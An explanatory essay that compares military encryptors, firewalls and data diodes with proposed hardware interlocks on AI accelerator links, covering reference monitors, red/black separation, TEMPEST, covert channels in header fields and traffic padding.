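# Inline encryptors, firewalls and data diodes as precedents for controls on AI chip links

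## What is an inline security device, and what would one do on an AI chip's links?

An inline security device is a separate piece of hardware that sits in a communication link and applies a rule to everything that crosses it, without changes to the equipment at either end. Governments have used such devices for half a century, mostly to encrypt traffic, and companies use them to keep intruders out of their networks. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed something similar for AI accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run large AI models. The device would monitor, and in some versions limit, what goes into and out of a chip, so that a company or a state could show that it is following a rule about AI development. The long record of the older devices, including their failures, is informative to the extent that the new task resembles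 the old ones.

### Protection in the wire and protection in the endpoints

Engineers call such a device a "bump in the wire". Kent and Seo (2005), in *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol*, use the term in the standard that defines IPsec, a family of protocols for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic packet by packet. Programmers can build IPsec into a computer's own networking software if they have the source code. They can also insert it between that software and the network card's driver (a "bump in the stack"), which suits old systems whose source code nobody can change. A bump in the wire runs IPsec on a dedicated processor on the line and leaves the computer unchanged. Kent and Seo call this arrangement common in military systems and in some commercial ones.

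Protection inside the computer shares a machine with everything else that runs there. Kent and Seo warn that flaws in the operating system, or a poor source of random numbers, can weaken IPsec however good the protocol is. A separate box has its own processor and software, so taking over the computer does not give an attacker control of the box. However, the box can inspect only what crosses the wire, and anyone who finds a second way out of the computer avoids it. It also usually has its own internet address, so an attacker can send packets to it.

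Wherever it runs, IPsec sets a boundary between a protected side and an unprotected side. When a packet arrives at the boundary, the device compares its addresses and a few other header fields with a database of rules written by the user or system administrator. The device then protects the packet cryptographically, discards it, or lets it cross without protection.

### Encryptors, firewalls and data diodes

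An encryptor takes in readable data on one side and sends out ciphertext on the other, and a second encryptor at the far end decrypts it. Someone who taps the line between them should learn nothing about the content. Engineers call the side that handles unencrypted secrets red and the side that handles encrypted or unclassified data black. Some information, such as the addresses the network needs for delivery, normally has to cross unencrypted.

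A firewall inspects traffic and passes only what its rules allow. A simple one checks addresses and the type of connection, while a more elaborate one reassembles the content and searches it for signs of an attack. IPsec's discard and bypass rules form a minimal firewall. Kent and Seo argue that this built-in firewall gives better control than a separate one next to an encryptor, because the rules can then rely on packets whose origin the cryptography has already established.

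A data diode lets data pass in one direction only. A typical design is an optical fibre with a transmitter but no receiver at one end, and a receiver but no transmitter at the other. Because the restriction is in the hardware, no software setting can reverse it. A power plant might use one to send readings to an office network without letting any data back in, and an intelligence agency might use one to bring material into a classified network without letting any data out.

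### Five criteria

To compare devices this different, it helps to have a common yardstick, and the usual one in computer security is older than most of them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The existing defences formed a barrier around the machine and everyone who used it. They were of no use against the person who worried Anderson, a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

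- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- **It is tamper-proof.** A check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- **It is small enough to verify.** Analysts must be able to examine and test it completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism comes to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,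 far too many to verify. Anderson took the successful break-ins as sufficient evidence that the mechanism could be tampered with.

The third requirement is the one that people most readily trade away, usually for testing. Anderson was sceptical of hired teams of attackers. If they break in, they have found some flaws and perhaps missed others, and if they fail, the state of the system is simply unknown. (At the time, no known team had failed.)

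Anderson held that a system had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, and an inline device, or "bump in the wire", is a retrofit by definition. The objection seems only partly right, because Anderson was criticizing patches to operating systems that were already too large to check, whereas a separate box can be small and built for its purpose from the start. But the box can serve as a reference monitor only for the link, and cannot control what happens inside the computer behind it.

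In practice, an inline device must also meet requirements for speed and availability. On speed, Anderson noted that a software check might be enough for a system that only answers queries, but that general use would need hardware. A device on a communication link must run at line rate, the full speed of the link. If it cannot keep up, the operator has a strong reason to route some traffic around it, and then it is no longer always invoked. Availability matters because all traffic runs through the device, so its failure either stops the link (it fails closed) or lets traffic through unchecked (it fails open). Anderson's model does not address such failures because it assumes hardware that works or tolerates its own faults, but an operator with thousands of links must deal with them constantly.

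These five criteria (always invoked, tamper-proof, verifiable, fast and available) are the ones by which to judge each precedent.

### The proposal for AI chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an inline device for AI accelerators. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. A companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), explains the motive. States will not restrict their own AI development without some assurance that their rivals will do the same, but ordinary inspections would expose commercial and military secrets, and the great powers would be unlikely to agree on an inspector. Hardware on the chip could instead check a claim locally and release only the result, for instance that a training run stayed below a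 certain number of operations. The party that operates the chips and makes the claim is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier.

The design centres on a guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor that monitors the accelerator, checks whether it has followed a rule and, if so, signs a certificate. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, and its makers could publish the whole design for outsiders to audit. It still needs some computing power, and Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of that of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, enough to recompute the work of one of the chip's 192 processing units and compare the results.

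A guarantee processor could get its information in several ways, such as reading the accelerator's memory or measuring its power consumption. The strongest arrangement in Petrie and Aarne is the interlock, a guarantee component that sits on the accelerator's main data path. If that path is the only way for data and instructions to enter, the interlock can observe all of them and hold them back. The accelerator can then be a black box, because nobody has to trust what it reports about itself. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data and, by controlling the keys, determine which other accelerators can read it. An interlock built as a separate relay or switch is plainly a bump in the wire. Petrie and Aarne also consider building it as a block within the accelerator chip, which is closer to protection built into the endpoint.

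A separate component that fits existing accelerators could arrive sooner than hardware built into the chip, though it would also be easier to detach. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the hardware built in would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace other chips in frontier AI development.

That is one reason for the last part of the design, a secure enclosure around the accelerator and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it, and reacts by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would destroy the chip's circuits with a voltage surge. The enclosure must also let out heat,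 up to 1,200 watts from a single chip. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably break the best enclosures now available, at a cost per chip that is difficult to estimate.

The choice of enclosure depends on whether the aim is to verify past use or to limit future use. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use. Suppose a state claims that it trained no model above some size last year. The verifier reads the signed certificates and inspects the enclosures. If an enclosure is broken, the certificates from that chip no longer count, and a large number of broken enclosures would reveal that the state had cheated. Now suppose the state promises to train no such model next year. It could later cut open every enclosure openly, remove the guarantee processors and keep using the chips. Tamper evidence would prove the breach but not prevent it. A binding limit therefore requires a chip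 that stops working before anyone can separate it from its guarantee processor.

Software alone can achieve only the first of these aims. Accelerators and their host computers can already sign a record of the programs they have run, but an operator can still run other programs without producing a record. Enforcement is optional in the proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect many uses to need only verification.

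### The links of an AI server

An AI server holds several accelerators, network cards, and one or more ordinary processors (the host) that manage the accelerators. An interlock could in principle sit on any link between these parts, and the links differ greatly in speed.

The fastest link is the one to memory. High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside the accelerator's processor, in the same package, and holds the numbers that make up the model. The next fastest links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect accelerators to each other. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip in a group computes a part and constantly exchanges intermediate results with the others. Commands and data from the host arrive over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards in ordinary computers, or over a faster proprietary link. The network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre.

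The table compares the figures Petrie and Aarne used for the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, with those NVIDIA now publishes for Rubin, its current generation, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. All figures are in terabytes per second (TB/s) and are for one accelerator unless otherwise noted.

| Link | What it connects | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Accelerator and its memory | about 3 | 19.2 |
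| NVLink | Accelerator and other accelerators | 0.9 | 3 |
| Host link | Accelerator and host processor | 0.128 (PCIe) | 1.8 per pair of accelerators (NVLink-C2C) |
| Network card | Server and data centre network | reached through PCIe | 0.45, both directions together |

Older pages give Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s and its NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. NVIDIA lowered both figures in autumn 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

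The PCIe speed of a Rubin chip is less certain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* lists a sixth-generation connection, while ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips 2026 conference lists a fifth-generation one. The sixth generation would run at about 0.26 TB/s, based on the comparison with NVLink-C2C in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and the fifth at about half that. PCIe is the slowest of the links in either case.

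For the speed criterion, the growth in link speed matters as much as the current speed. NVLink went from 0.9 TB/s on NVIDIA's H100 to 1.8 TB/s on its Blackwell chips and 3 TB/s on Rubin. An interlock that just kept up with the H100's NVLink would handle less than a third of the traffic on Rubin's. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a device on the main data path may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster, while a passive sensor may not.

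### Owners, rule-setters and adversaries

The same kind of device can serve very different parties. For each device, the table lists the usual owner, who sets the rule and who has a motive to defeat it.

| Device | Usual owner | Who sets the rule | Who might want to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryptor | The organisation whose data it protects | That organisation, or the government whose secrets it carries | Eavesdroppers on the line |
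| Firewall | The organisation whose network it protects | Its administrators | Outside attackers, and insiders or malicious software trying to get data out |
| Data diode | The operator of the protected network | The operator, by choosing the direction at installation; the hardware then fixes it | Attackers trying to get in, or insiders trying to get secrets out |
| AI interlock | The company or state that runs the accelerators | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Thieves of AI models and, where others set the rule, the owner |

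The last row covers two situations, because Petrie and colleagues leave open who controls the rules. If the owner does, an interlock that encrypts a model's weights to protect them from theft does much the same job as an ordinary encryptor. If a group of states does, the device may have to constrain the party that owns, houses and powers it.

Anderson's malicious user, who also had legitimate access to the machine, is perhaps the closest earlier parallel to that owner. But Anderson could assume physical security because the user sat at a terminal and the Air Force guarded the computer. An AI chip under an international agreement would be in the prover's own building, so the secure enclosure would have to provide that security.

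## How do military encryptors separate plaintext from ciphertext?

In a military encryptor, user data can pass from the red side to the black side only through a cryptographic unit, which encrypts it. This is meant to keep secrets from leaking even if most of the device's hardware and software is faulty or hostile. A verifier would want something similar from an interlock, since the accelerator behind it is too complex to check and belongs to someone else.

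### The path of a packet

Suppose that a computer on a secret network at one military base sends a packet to a computer at another base, over lines that an enemy might tap. Each base has an encryptor at the edge of its network. In the first encryptor, the packet passes through five parts:

1. The red interface receives the packet, in plaintext, over the cable from the computer.
2. The red processor reads the destination address, checks whether the two computers may communicate and selects the key for that connection.
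3. The cryptographic unit encrypts the packet and adds an authentication code, which lets the other encryptor detect any change.
4. The black processor wraps the ciphertext in a new packet, addressed to the other encryptor, and runs the protocols of the outside network.
5. The black interface sends the new packet out.

At the other base, the packet goes through the same parts in reverse order. The black processor needs the address to deliver the packet, so the address crosses unencrypted through a path called the designed bypass.

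The division can be inconvenient. Weissman and Levin (2011) report in *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* that they forgot about pings, the short messages network equipment sends to check that a computer is reachable. A router on the outside network has no key, so it could not send a readable ping to a classified computer, and a readable reply would have meant sending a message from the classified side to the unclassified one. They solved this by running network software on both sides of the encryptor. The black side answers pings from outside with a generic reply, the red side answers pings from inside, and no pings or replies cross between them. As a result, a router can no longer learn from a ping whether the computer behind the encryptor is working.

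### Leaks through the air and the power supply

Separate processors prevent software from copying plaintext to the wrong side. Separate wiring and power supplies are meant to stop plaintext from leaking as electrical signals, a problem engineers discovered by accident. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. *TEMPEST*, a history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) produced in 1972 and later declassified, describes how a Bell researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the mixer stepped. On closer examination, the researcher could read the plaintext from the spikes.

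The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the cipher machine's emissions outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from the Signal Corps' cryptographic centre in New York and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the plaintext without breaking the cipher. In 1951 the CIA found the problem again when it read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Every other cipher machine that American analysts then examined also radiated, and in rotor machines the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving.

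Engineers call such leaks compromising emanations, and TEMPEST is the NSA's cover name for the problem. Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering the lines that left it and masking its signals with others. But the Signal Corps rejected Bell's improved mixer, which was so thoroughly encased that it overheated and was hard to maintain. (The secure enclosure for AI chips poses the same conflict between sealing and cooling.) Commanders were instead told to control the area around their equipment, at first a zone 100 feet in diameter and later 200 feet in every direction. Officials chose the larger distance because it was the most they thought the majority of stations could manage.

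A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, treats red/black separation and TEMPEST as distinct. Red/black separation keeps red equipment away from black equipment, while TEMPEST covers the measures against emanations. A building with correct red/black separation can still fall short on TEMPEST. The two overlap in the wiring. If red and black circuits share a power supply, fluctuations from the red circuits can leave the building on the black side's lines. A red cable can also induce a faint copy of its signal in a black cable beside it.

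US defence rules therefore set minimum distances between red and black equipment and lines. The checklist in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025) requires one metre between red equipment and any black equipment or line connected to a radio transmitter, because the transmitter might broadcast signals picked up from the red equipment. For black lines that leave the controlled area directly, the minimum is 30 centimetres. A companion rule for cables, also on STIG Viewer, requires 5 centimetres between red and black lines, or 15 if they run in parallel for more than 30 metres, unless metal conduit separates them.

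### From the KG-84 to HAIPE

The KG-84, an NSA encryptor of the 1980s, used the simplest form of this design. It encrypted the stream of bits on a single landline, microwave or satellite link, and a matching unit at the other end decrypted it. Operators loaded the same key into both units, usually from punched paper tape, and access control consisted of deciding who received the tape.

Link encryption is poorly suited to packet networks because every switch must decrypt the traffic to read each packet's address. Every switch therefore needs as much protection as the computers at the ends. Engineers dealt with this problem on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. Stephen Kent, who co-wrote the IPsec standard, and another engineer, Howard Weiss, recall the early devices in *Network Encryption*, a collection of messages from a 1990s mailing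 list.

The first was the Private Line Interface, which the company BBN developed in the early 1970s and the NSA approved for limited use from 1975. It consisted of a red processor, a government encryption unit (a KG-34 according to Kent, a KG-30 according to Weiss) and a black processor. The device encrypted the contents of each packet but left the ARPANET header readable, so the switches could deliver packets without keys. Operators had to load the keys by hand because of restrictions on the encryption unit.

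Black-Crypto-Red, an experimental device that BBN and Collins Radio built between 1975 and 1980, automated this step. It used commercial chips for DES, a published cipher, and obtained its keys over the network from a key distribution centre. Two computers can exchange readable data only if their encryptors share a key, so whoever runs the centre can also decide which computers may communicate, whatever software they run.

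BLACKER, which the NSA funded for the military's Defense Data Network, used the same central model, with one centre for access control and another for keys. Installers started each unit from a data carrier that held its site identity, its security level and the identities of the two centres. BLACKER was meant to reach A1, the highest class in the Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, which required a formal specification of the design and mathematical proofs about it. The programme began in the late 1970s, but no devices were fielded until the late 1980s. In case of delay, the government had paid BBN for a simpler device with a KG-84 inside and keys loaded by hand, but Kent recalls that it was never really deployed.

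Motorola's CANEWARE, another programme of the 1980s, adopted FIREFLY, an NSA public-key method that lets two encryptors agree on a key themselves, so no centre has to supply one for each conversation. HAIPE, the NSA's later specification for encryptors on internet networks, builds on IPsec. Each device now makes the access decision itself. It looks up a packet's destination in its own tables and chooses the encrypted tunnel, or sets one up according to its stored rules. For messages to many recipients at once, operators can load the same key into all the devices in advance, much as they did with the KG-84. The common specification is also supposed to let devices from different manufacturers work together, which matters in a network of thousands.

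### Why most of the encryptor need not be trusted

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) makes the clearest argument for the red/black design. At the time, designers of secure computers tried to put all protection into a kernel, a small core of the operating system that would enforce a single policy on every other program. But ordinary functions had to break the policy. For example, a program that managed a shared printer had to read files of every classification, so it had to run at the highest level. The policy forbade programs at that level to alter anything at a lower one, because this could pass information downwards. The program therefore could not delete an unclassified file after printing it. Designers exempted such programs from the policy, but then each exempt program had to be verified too, and nobody knew exactly what to prove about it.

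Rushby's alternative was to put each function in its own box and limit the wires between boxes. One of Rushby's examples is an encryptor with four boxes: a red processor, a cryptographic unit, a black processor and a "censor" that checks messages that bypass the cryptographic unit. User data must never reach the network in plaintext, even if the red processor's software is malicious, because that software is too large and complex to verify. The red processor can send data out only through the cryptographic unit, which encrypts it, or through the bypass, where the censor passes only messages with the rigid form of a protocol exchange. The black processor's software can be malicious too, since it never receives the user data in plaintext. Because the cryptographic unit is a trusted physical device, only the censor's software needs to be verified.

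This is a strong result, but it covers only confidentiality. Hostile red software can still drop packets. If it chooses among several keys, someone also has to check the choice, or correctly encrypted data could go to the wrong recipient. It can also signal to an outside accomplice through the length or timing of its messages. Weissman and Levin made all messages the same length and sent random dummy messages to hide the timing. The guidance they followed let designers accept a covert storage channel (which works through stored values or message attributes) of less than 10 bits per second, but required them to close any above 100. Saying that the red software "need not be trusted" therefore means that someone has judged the remaining leak too slow to matter.

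Rushby also showed how to run all four functions on a single processor, which costs less than using four boxes. This requires a separation kernel, which gives each program an environment that the program cannot distinguish from a machine of its own. The kernel only keeps the programs apart, except for a few specified channels. It enforces no policy about secrets, and the censor still enforces its own rule.

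Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment built a kernel of this kind, the Secure User Environment, for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data, whereas the security mechanism that Anderson had found unverifiable had at least 200,000 instructions. The designers kept the kernel small mainly by leaving out features. Each program had a fixed area of memory and ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, because DMA bypasses the hardware that keeps programs in their own areas.

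Rushby then asked what one would have to prove about such a kernel. Let X be the state of the whole machine before it carries out an operation for the red program, and Y the state afterwards. RED(X) is the part of that state that the red program can observe, and BLACK(X) the part that the black program can observe. Two conditions must hold:

- RED(Y) = *op*(RED(X)), where *op* is the operation that the red program would have performed on a machine of its own.
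- BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X), so that the operation changes nothing the black program can observe.

Four more conditions extend this to input and output devices and to the order of operations. A red device's effect on the red program's view may depend only on what the device does and on what the view was before. Other devices must not change that view. The output of red devices, and the machine's next operation for the red program, may depend only on that view. The same conditions apply to the black program and black devices.

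Together these conditions describe complete isolation, but an encryptor whose two sides are completely isolated is useless. Rushby's solution was to cut the permitted channels on paper and then try to prove that the altered system is isolated. A channel in software is a piece of memory that one program writes and another reads, so he cut it by replacing that memory with two unconnected pieces, one for each program. If the proof succeeds, the original system had no channels other than the permitted ones.

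### What the highest assurance cost

The fielded BLACKER had one processor, with the cryptographic unit attached to its internal bus, a design Kent calls revolutionary. This seems to reduce the hardware needed, but software rather than wiring has to keep red (plaintext) and black (ciphertext) data apart, and that software must be proven to do so.

A proof of that kind limits the changes a customer can request later. Clark Weissman led BLACKER's security development, and Weissman and Levin, citing Weissman's 1992 paper *BLACKER*, describe a proposed override that would have let operators suspend the access policy in an emergency and restore it afterwards. The change looked harmless, and an informal review might well have approved it, but it introduced a subtle inconsistency that made the security theorems impossible to prove. Work on the proofs and the project stopped. The developers compromised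 by letting the override relax the rules about which individuals may have access, while keeping the rules about classification levels in force at all times. The theorems held again, and the customer was delighted.

The gateway that Weissman and Levin worked on later, also to the highest standard, took seven years. Even a fairly simple design can require hundreds of pages of formal specification. In their experience, only about a tenth of a specification describes what a system does under ideal conditions, and the rest describes what it does when something goes wrong. Testing was still necessary despite the proofs. The encryptors first exchanged keys over the network, on the assumption that no users were connected yet, but penetration testers showed that an attacker could already be there and capture the keys. The fix was a removable memory card with a key for each computer, similar to BLACKER's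 data carrier. Management ended funding before certification was complete because it saw no market for the product.

### An accelerator as the red side

In Rushby's terms, the accelerator is the red processor, the interlock takes the place of the cryptographic unit, and the data centre's network is the black side. If the interlock is the only way into and out of the accelerator, nobody has to verify the accelerator, its drivers or the model running on it.

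The argument applies almost unchanged to an interlock that only encrypts. To enforce a rule that limits how many accelerators may work together, a key centre like Black-Crypto-Red's, controlled by several states, could issue shared keys only within groups of the permitted size. Accelerators in different groups could not read each other's data, and the interlocks would not have to interpret it. The weak point is again the bypass, because an AI system has to deliver its results in readable form, and an operator could use that route to carry data between groups. The rule would therefore also need to limit how much readable data may enter or leave a group.

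The argument does not hold for rules about what the accelerator is computing, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Ciphertext is safe to release whatever went into the cryptographic unit, but a guarantee processor has to interpret its input correctly to check compliance. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in a large job may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplications, so the guarantee processor has to track how data moves between accelerators to identify the overall computation. Petrie and colleagues list robust algorithms for checking compliance as research still to be done. Everyone would have to trust this software, but the prover, who would choose its input, may want it to give the wrong result.

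Rushby's censor is a closer precedent for a control on AI chip links, because both have to judge what they let through. The censor can be simple because protocol messages are short and follow a rigid format, and even then it only reduces the leak to an acceptable rate. Accelerators exchange large arrays of numbers, in which disguised data would be much harder to find. If one millionth of the traffic on a Rubin chip's NVLink connection were disguised data, the leak would exceed 20 million bits per second at full speed. That is far too much by the standards for military encryptors. It may still be tolerable if the aim is to limit joint training, which normally requires far more traffic between chips, but not if the aim is to stop the theft of a short secret such as a key.

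Rushby also describes the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one under a rule that depended fully on what the messages meant. Messages going up to the more classified system went through freely, while a security officer viewed each message going down on a screen and decided whether to release it. The underlying kernel allowed only upward flow, so the downward path needed programs exempt from that restriction, and verifying them took far more resources than planned. The designers left the hardest judgment to a person, but a person can't review messages at terabytes per second.

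Rushby's advice to keep the trusted part small and control every path around it applies in every case. Petrie and Aarne's ideal interlock follows this advice. It would have direct access to a simple part of the data path, such as a buffer, and would control the encryption hardware, while the complicated logic for performance would stay outside it. If the interlock is a block within the accelerator chip, however, the separation is no longer physical, and the designers would need something like Rushby's proof to show that the accelerator cannot influence it. DMA makes this harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could use DMA to read the accelerator's internal data, which is safe only if the accelerator has no such access to the interlock. The British designers could ban DMA, but AI servers depend on it for speed.

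The initial key exchange would also need more protection than it had in Weissman and Levin's gateway. They describe a classic attack in which someone forces a secure system to restart and attacks it before its defences are up. An outsider has to find a way to cause the restart, but the operator of an AI chip can switch the power off and on.

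## What leaves an encryptor unencrypted, and what can be read from encrypted traffic?

Besides the address, routers outside an encryptor may read a packet's Differentiated Services (DS) field, six bits that request a priority, for instance so that a voice call does not wait behind a file transfer. Two more bits, the Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) field, let an overloaded router mark a packet to signal that the sender should slow down. The IETF, the body that sets internet standards, notes in a draft on tunnels that IPsec can neither encrypt nor authenticate the ECN field, because routers must be able to change it on the way.

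### What the filter lets through

All this information crosses through the designed bypass, where a censor checks it in Rushby's 1981 design. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) simplifies the check. The censor may not need to pass real headers, because the red side can send just the destination and a few other essentials, and the black side can build a new header from them. A short record with fixed fields is easier to check than a header with optional parts.

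The filter also has to be isolated from its neighbours. If the black software could read all of the filter's memory, it could read data from the red side that the filter had not yet checked. Rushby therefore gives each connection a port, a small area of memory that the sending component writes and the receiving component can only read. The filter has to run on bare hardware or with a minimal software library, because on a full operating system it would be only as trustworthy as that system.

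IPsec has a standard set of rules for the same problem. In its tunnel mode, each packet has two headers: the original one, now encrypted, and an outer one that the routers read. Kent and Seo specify field by field how the two headers may affect each other:

| Field | Outer header on the way out | Effect on the original header at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | The two ends of the tunnel | None |
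| DS (priority) | Copied from the original, or a fixed value if the administrator prefers | None by default |
| ECN (congestion) | Copied from the original | Only a legitimate congestion mark carries over |
| "Don't fragment" flag (IPv4) | Copied, set or cleared, as configured | None |
| Options and extension headers | Never copied | None |

An eavesdropper between two sites therefore sees the addresses of the two encryptors but not those of the computers behind them. The rules also prevent the receiving encryptor from copying the outer packet's priority into the original packet, because an attacker on the line could alter that priority and disrupt other traffic on the protected network.

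### A covert channel in the priority field

Copying the DS field outward is the default, and it opens a covert channel. Suppose that malicious software on the red side can choose the priority of every packet freely. Six bits allow 64 different values, so an accomplice who taps the line outside learns six bits from each packet. At one million packets per second, the channel carries up to

6 bits × 1,000,000 packets per second = 6 million bits per second (6 Mb/s).

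With packets of 1,500 bytes, this is a link of 12 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and the channel is only one part in 2,000 of the traffic. But it would leak a 256-bit key in 43 packets, and its rate is 60,000 times the 100 bits per second above which Weissman and Levin's guidance required designers to close a channel. Lost or reordered packets would slow the accomplice somewhat, as would a router that changed the field before the tap.

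An encryptor can close the channel by writing the same value into every packet, so that the field carries no information, but then the voice call waits behind the file transfer. Kent and Seo leave the local administrator to decide whether the risk from the channel outweighs the benefit of copying the value. An encryptor that allowed only two priorities would still leak up to 1 Mb/s. To get below 100 bits per second with all 64 values, it would have to hold each value for about a sixteenth of a second, during which urgent and ordinary packets would share one priority.

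Fixing the DS field closes only that channel. If the encryptor copies the ECN field, red software gains two more bits per packet. If it can send to 16 different sites, its choice of destination gives four. Packet length is worse, because even 256 distinguishable lengths give eight bits per packet, more than the priority field. Prendergast (2017), in *Covert Channels over Network Traffic*, a technical note for Australia's defence department, adds that messages scrubbed of all hidden content can still carry information in their timing. (Even bare acknowledgements can do so.)

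### Plaintext mode

Plaintext mode is different from a designed bypass: an operator turns encryption off, and the user's data itself goes out in readable form. The KG-84C, a version of the KG-84 that grew out of a US Navy programme for high-frequency radio, had such a mode. It is useful when the station at the other end has no working key, but a mistake exposes everything on the line. (Network engineers also speak of a bypass when a switch routes traffic around a failed appliance, which is different again.)

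Commercial encryption modules can have a similar capability. The US government's standard for them is FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), by the security testing company atsec, summarizes the changes from the previous version. A module that has a bypass must now test it at power-up, before normal operation begins, as well as in later conditional tests. It must also use an approved integrity technique to protect any stored settings that govern the bypass, such as a list of destinations whose traffic stays unencrypted, and every change to them requires a new integrity value. In the error state, the module must not output any data, so it fails closed.

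These safeguards deal with faults and corrupted settings, but they do little to stop an authorised operator from deliberately turning encryption off, because an ordinary encryptor is meant to serve its operator. An interlock that has to constrain its operator should have no plaintext mode, or one that only the verifier can enable.

### What an eavesdropper learns without decrypting

Even when the cipher is sound and the bypass passes only what it should, traffic analysis can reveal who sends to whom, when and how much. Older link encryptors could hide nearly all of this. On a synchronous line, both ends follow a common clock and a bit crosses at every tick. The KG-84A encrypted such lines at up to 256 kilobits per second. If the equipment encrypts filler whenever no message is waiting, an eavesdropper sees a constant stream of random-looking bits and cannot tell whether any messages are being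 sent. The addresses inside the stream are encrypted too.

A packet encryptor lacks this advantage. It normally sends a packet when a computer behind it does, and the encrypted packet is about as long as the original plus a fixed amount. A file transfer shows up as a run of full-sized packets and a voice call as a steady series of small ones. An observer may learn something just from a sudden rise in traffic between two bases.

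### Padding and constant-rate tunnels

The obvious defence is to make all messages the same length and send dummy messages, as Weissman and Levin did. IPsec has long allowed both, but they add a lot of traffic. Each outer packet carries only one original packet, so sending a 40-byte acknowledgement in a 1,500-byte outer packet adds 1,406 bytes of overhead.

A 2023 standard, RFC 9347 (Hopps, *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*), removes most of that waste. The encryptor sends packets of equal size, here called containers, at a constant rate. The administrator sets the rate by choosing a bandwidth and a container size. For example, 1 Gb/s divided into 1,500-byte containers is about 83,000 containers per second. The encryptor packs the original packets end to end, cuts them wherever a container is full and pads only when it has nothing left to send.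 In one example from the standard, four containers of 1,400 usable bytes carry packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes, with padding at the end. A number at the start of each container gives the position where the next original packet begins, so the receiver can find its place again after a loss.

Hopps also calculated how much of a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link remains for the original packets when the outer packets are 1,500 bytes long:

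| Size of original packets | Plain Ethernet | IPsec, no padding | IPsec with padding | Constant-rate tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 47.6% | 35.1% | 2.6% | 93.8% |
| 576 bytes | 93.8% | 88.6% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| 1,442 bytes | 97.4% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 1,500 bytes | 97.5% | 95.3% | 48.8% | 93.8% |

The new tunnel carries small packets more efficiently than even unencrypted Ethernet does, because many of them share one set of Ethernet headers. Efficiency for padded packets drops between 1,442 and 1,500 bytes because the larger ones no longer fit in one outer packet and need two. The added delay is at most about 1.2 microseconds in this setting.

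However, these figures assume that there is always something to send. The constant rate wastes the most bandwidth when the link is quiet. If a site needs 10 Gb/s at its busiest and 1 Gb/s on average, nine tenths of what its tunnel sends is padding. A tunnel that never adjusts its rate can also crowd out other traffic, so Hopps permits it only where the user controls the entire path. Elsewhere, the tunnel must slow down when the network is congested. An observer can see the slowdown, but it reveals nothing about the contents as long as the user's own traffic does not cause the congestion.

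The standard also addresses the header channels. The encryptor should not copy the DS field by default, and Hopps advises against enabling ECN by default because its bits could serve as a covert channel.

### The topic of an encrypted conversation

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted conversations with 28 AI chatbot models from major providers to measure how much the size and timing of the traffic can reveal. A chatbot produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, encrypts these conversations and adds a constant amount to each piece of data, so the size of an encrypted record shows the length of the text inside.

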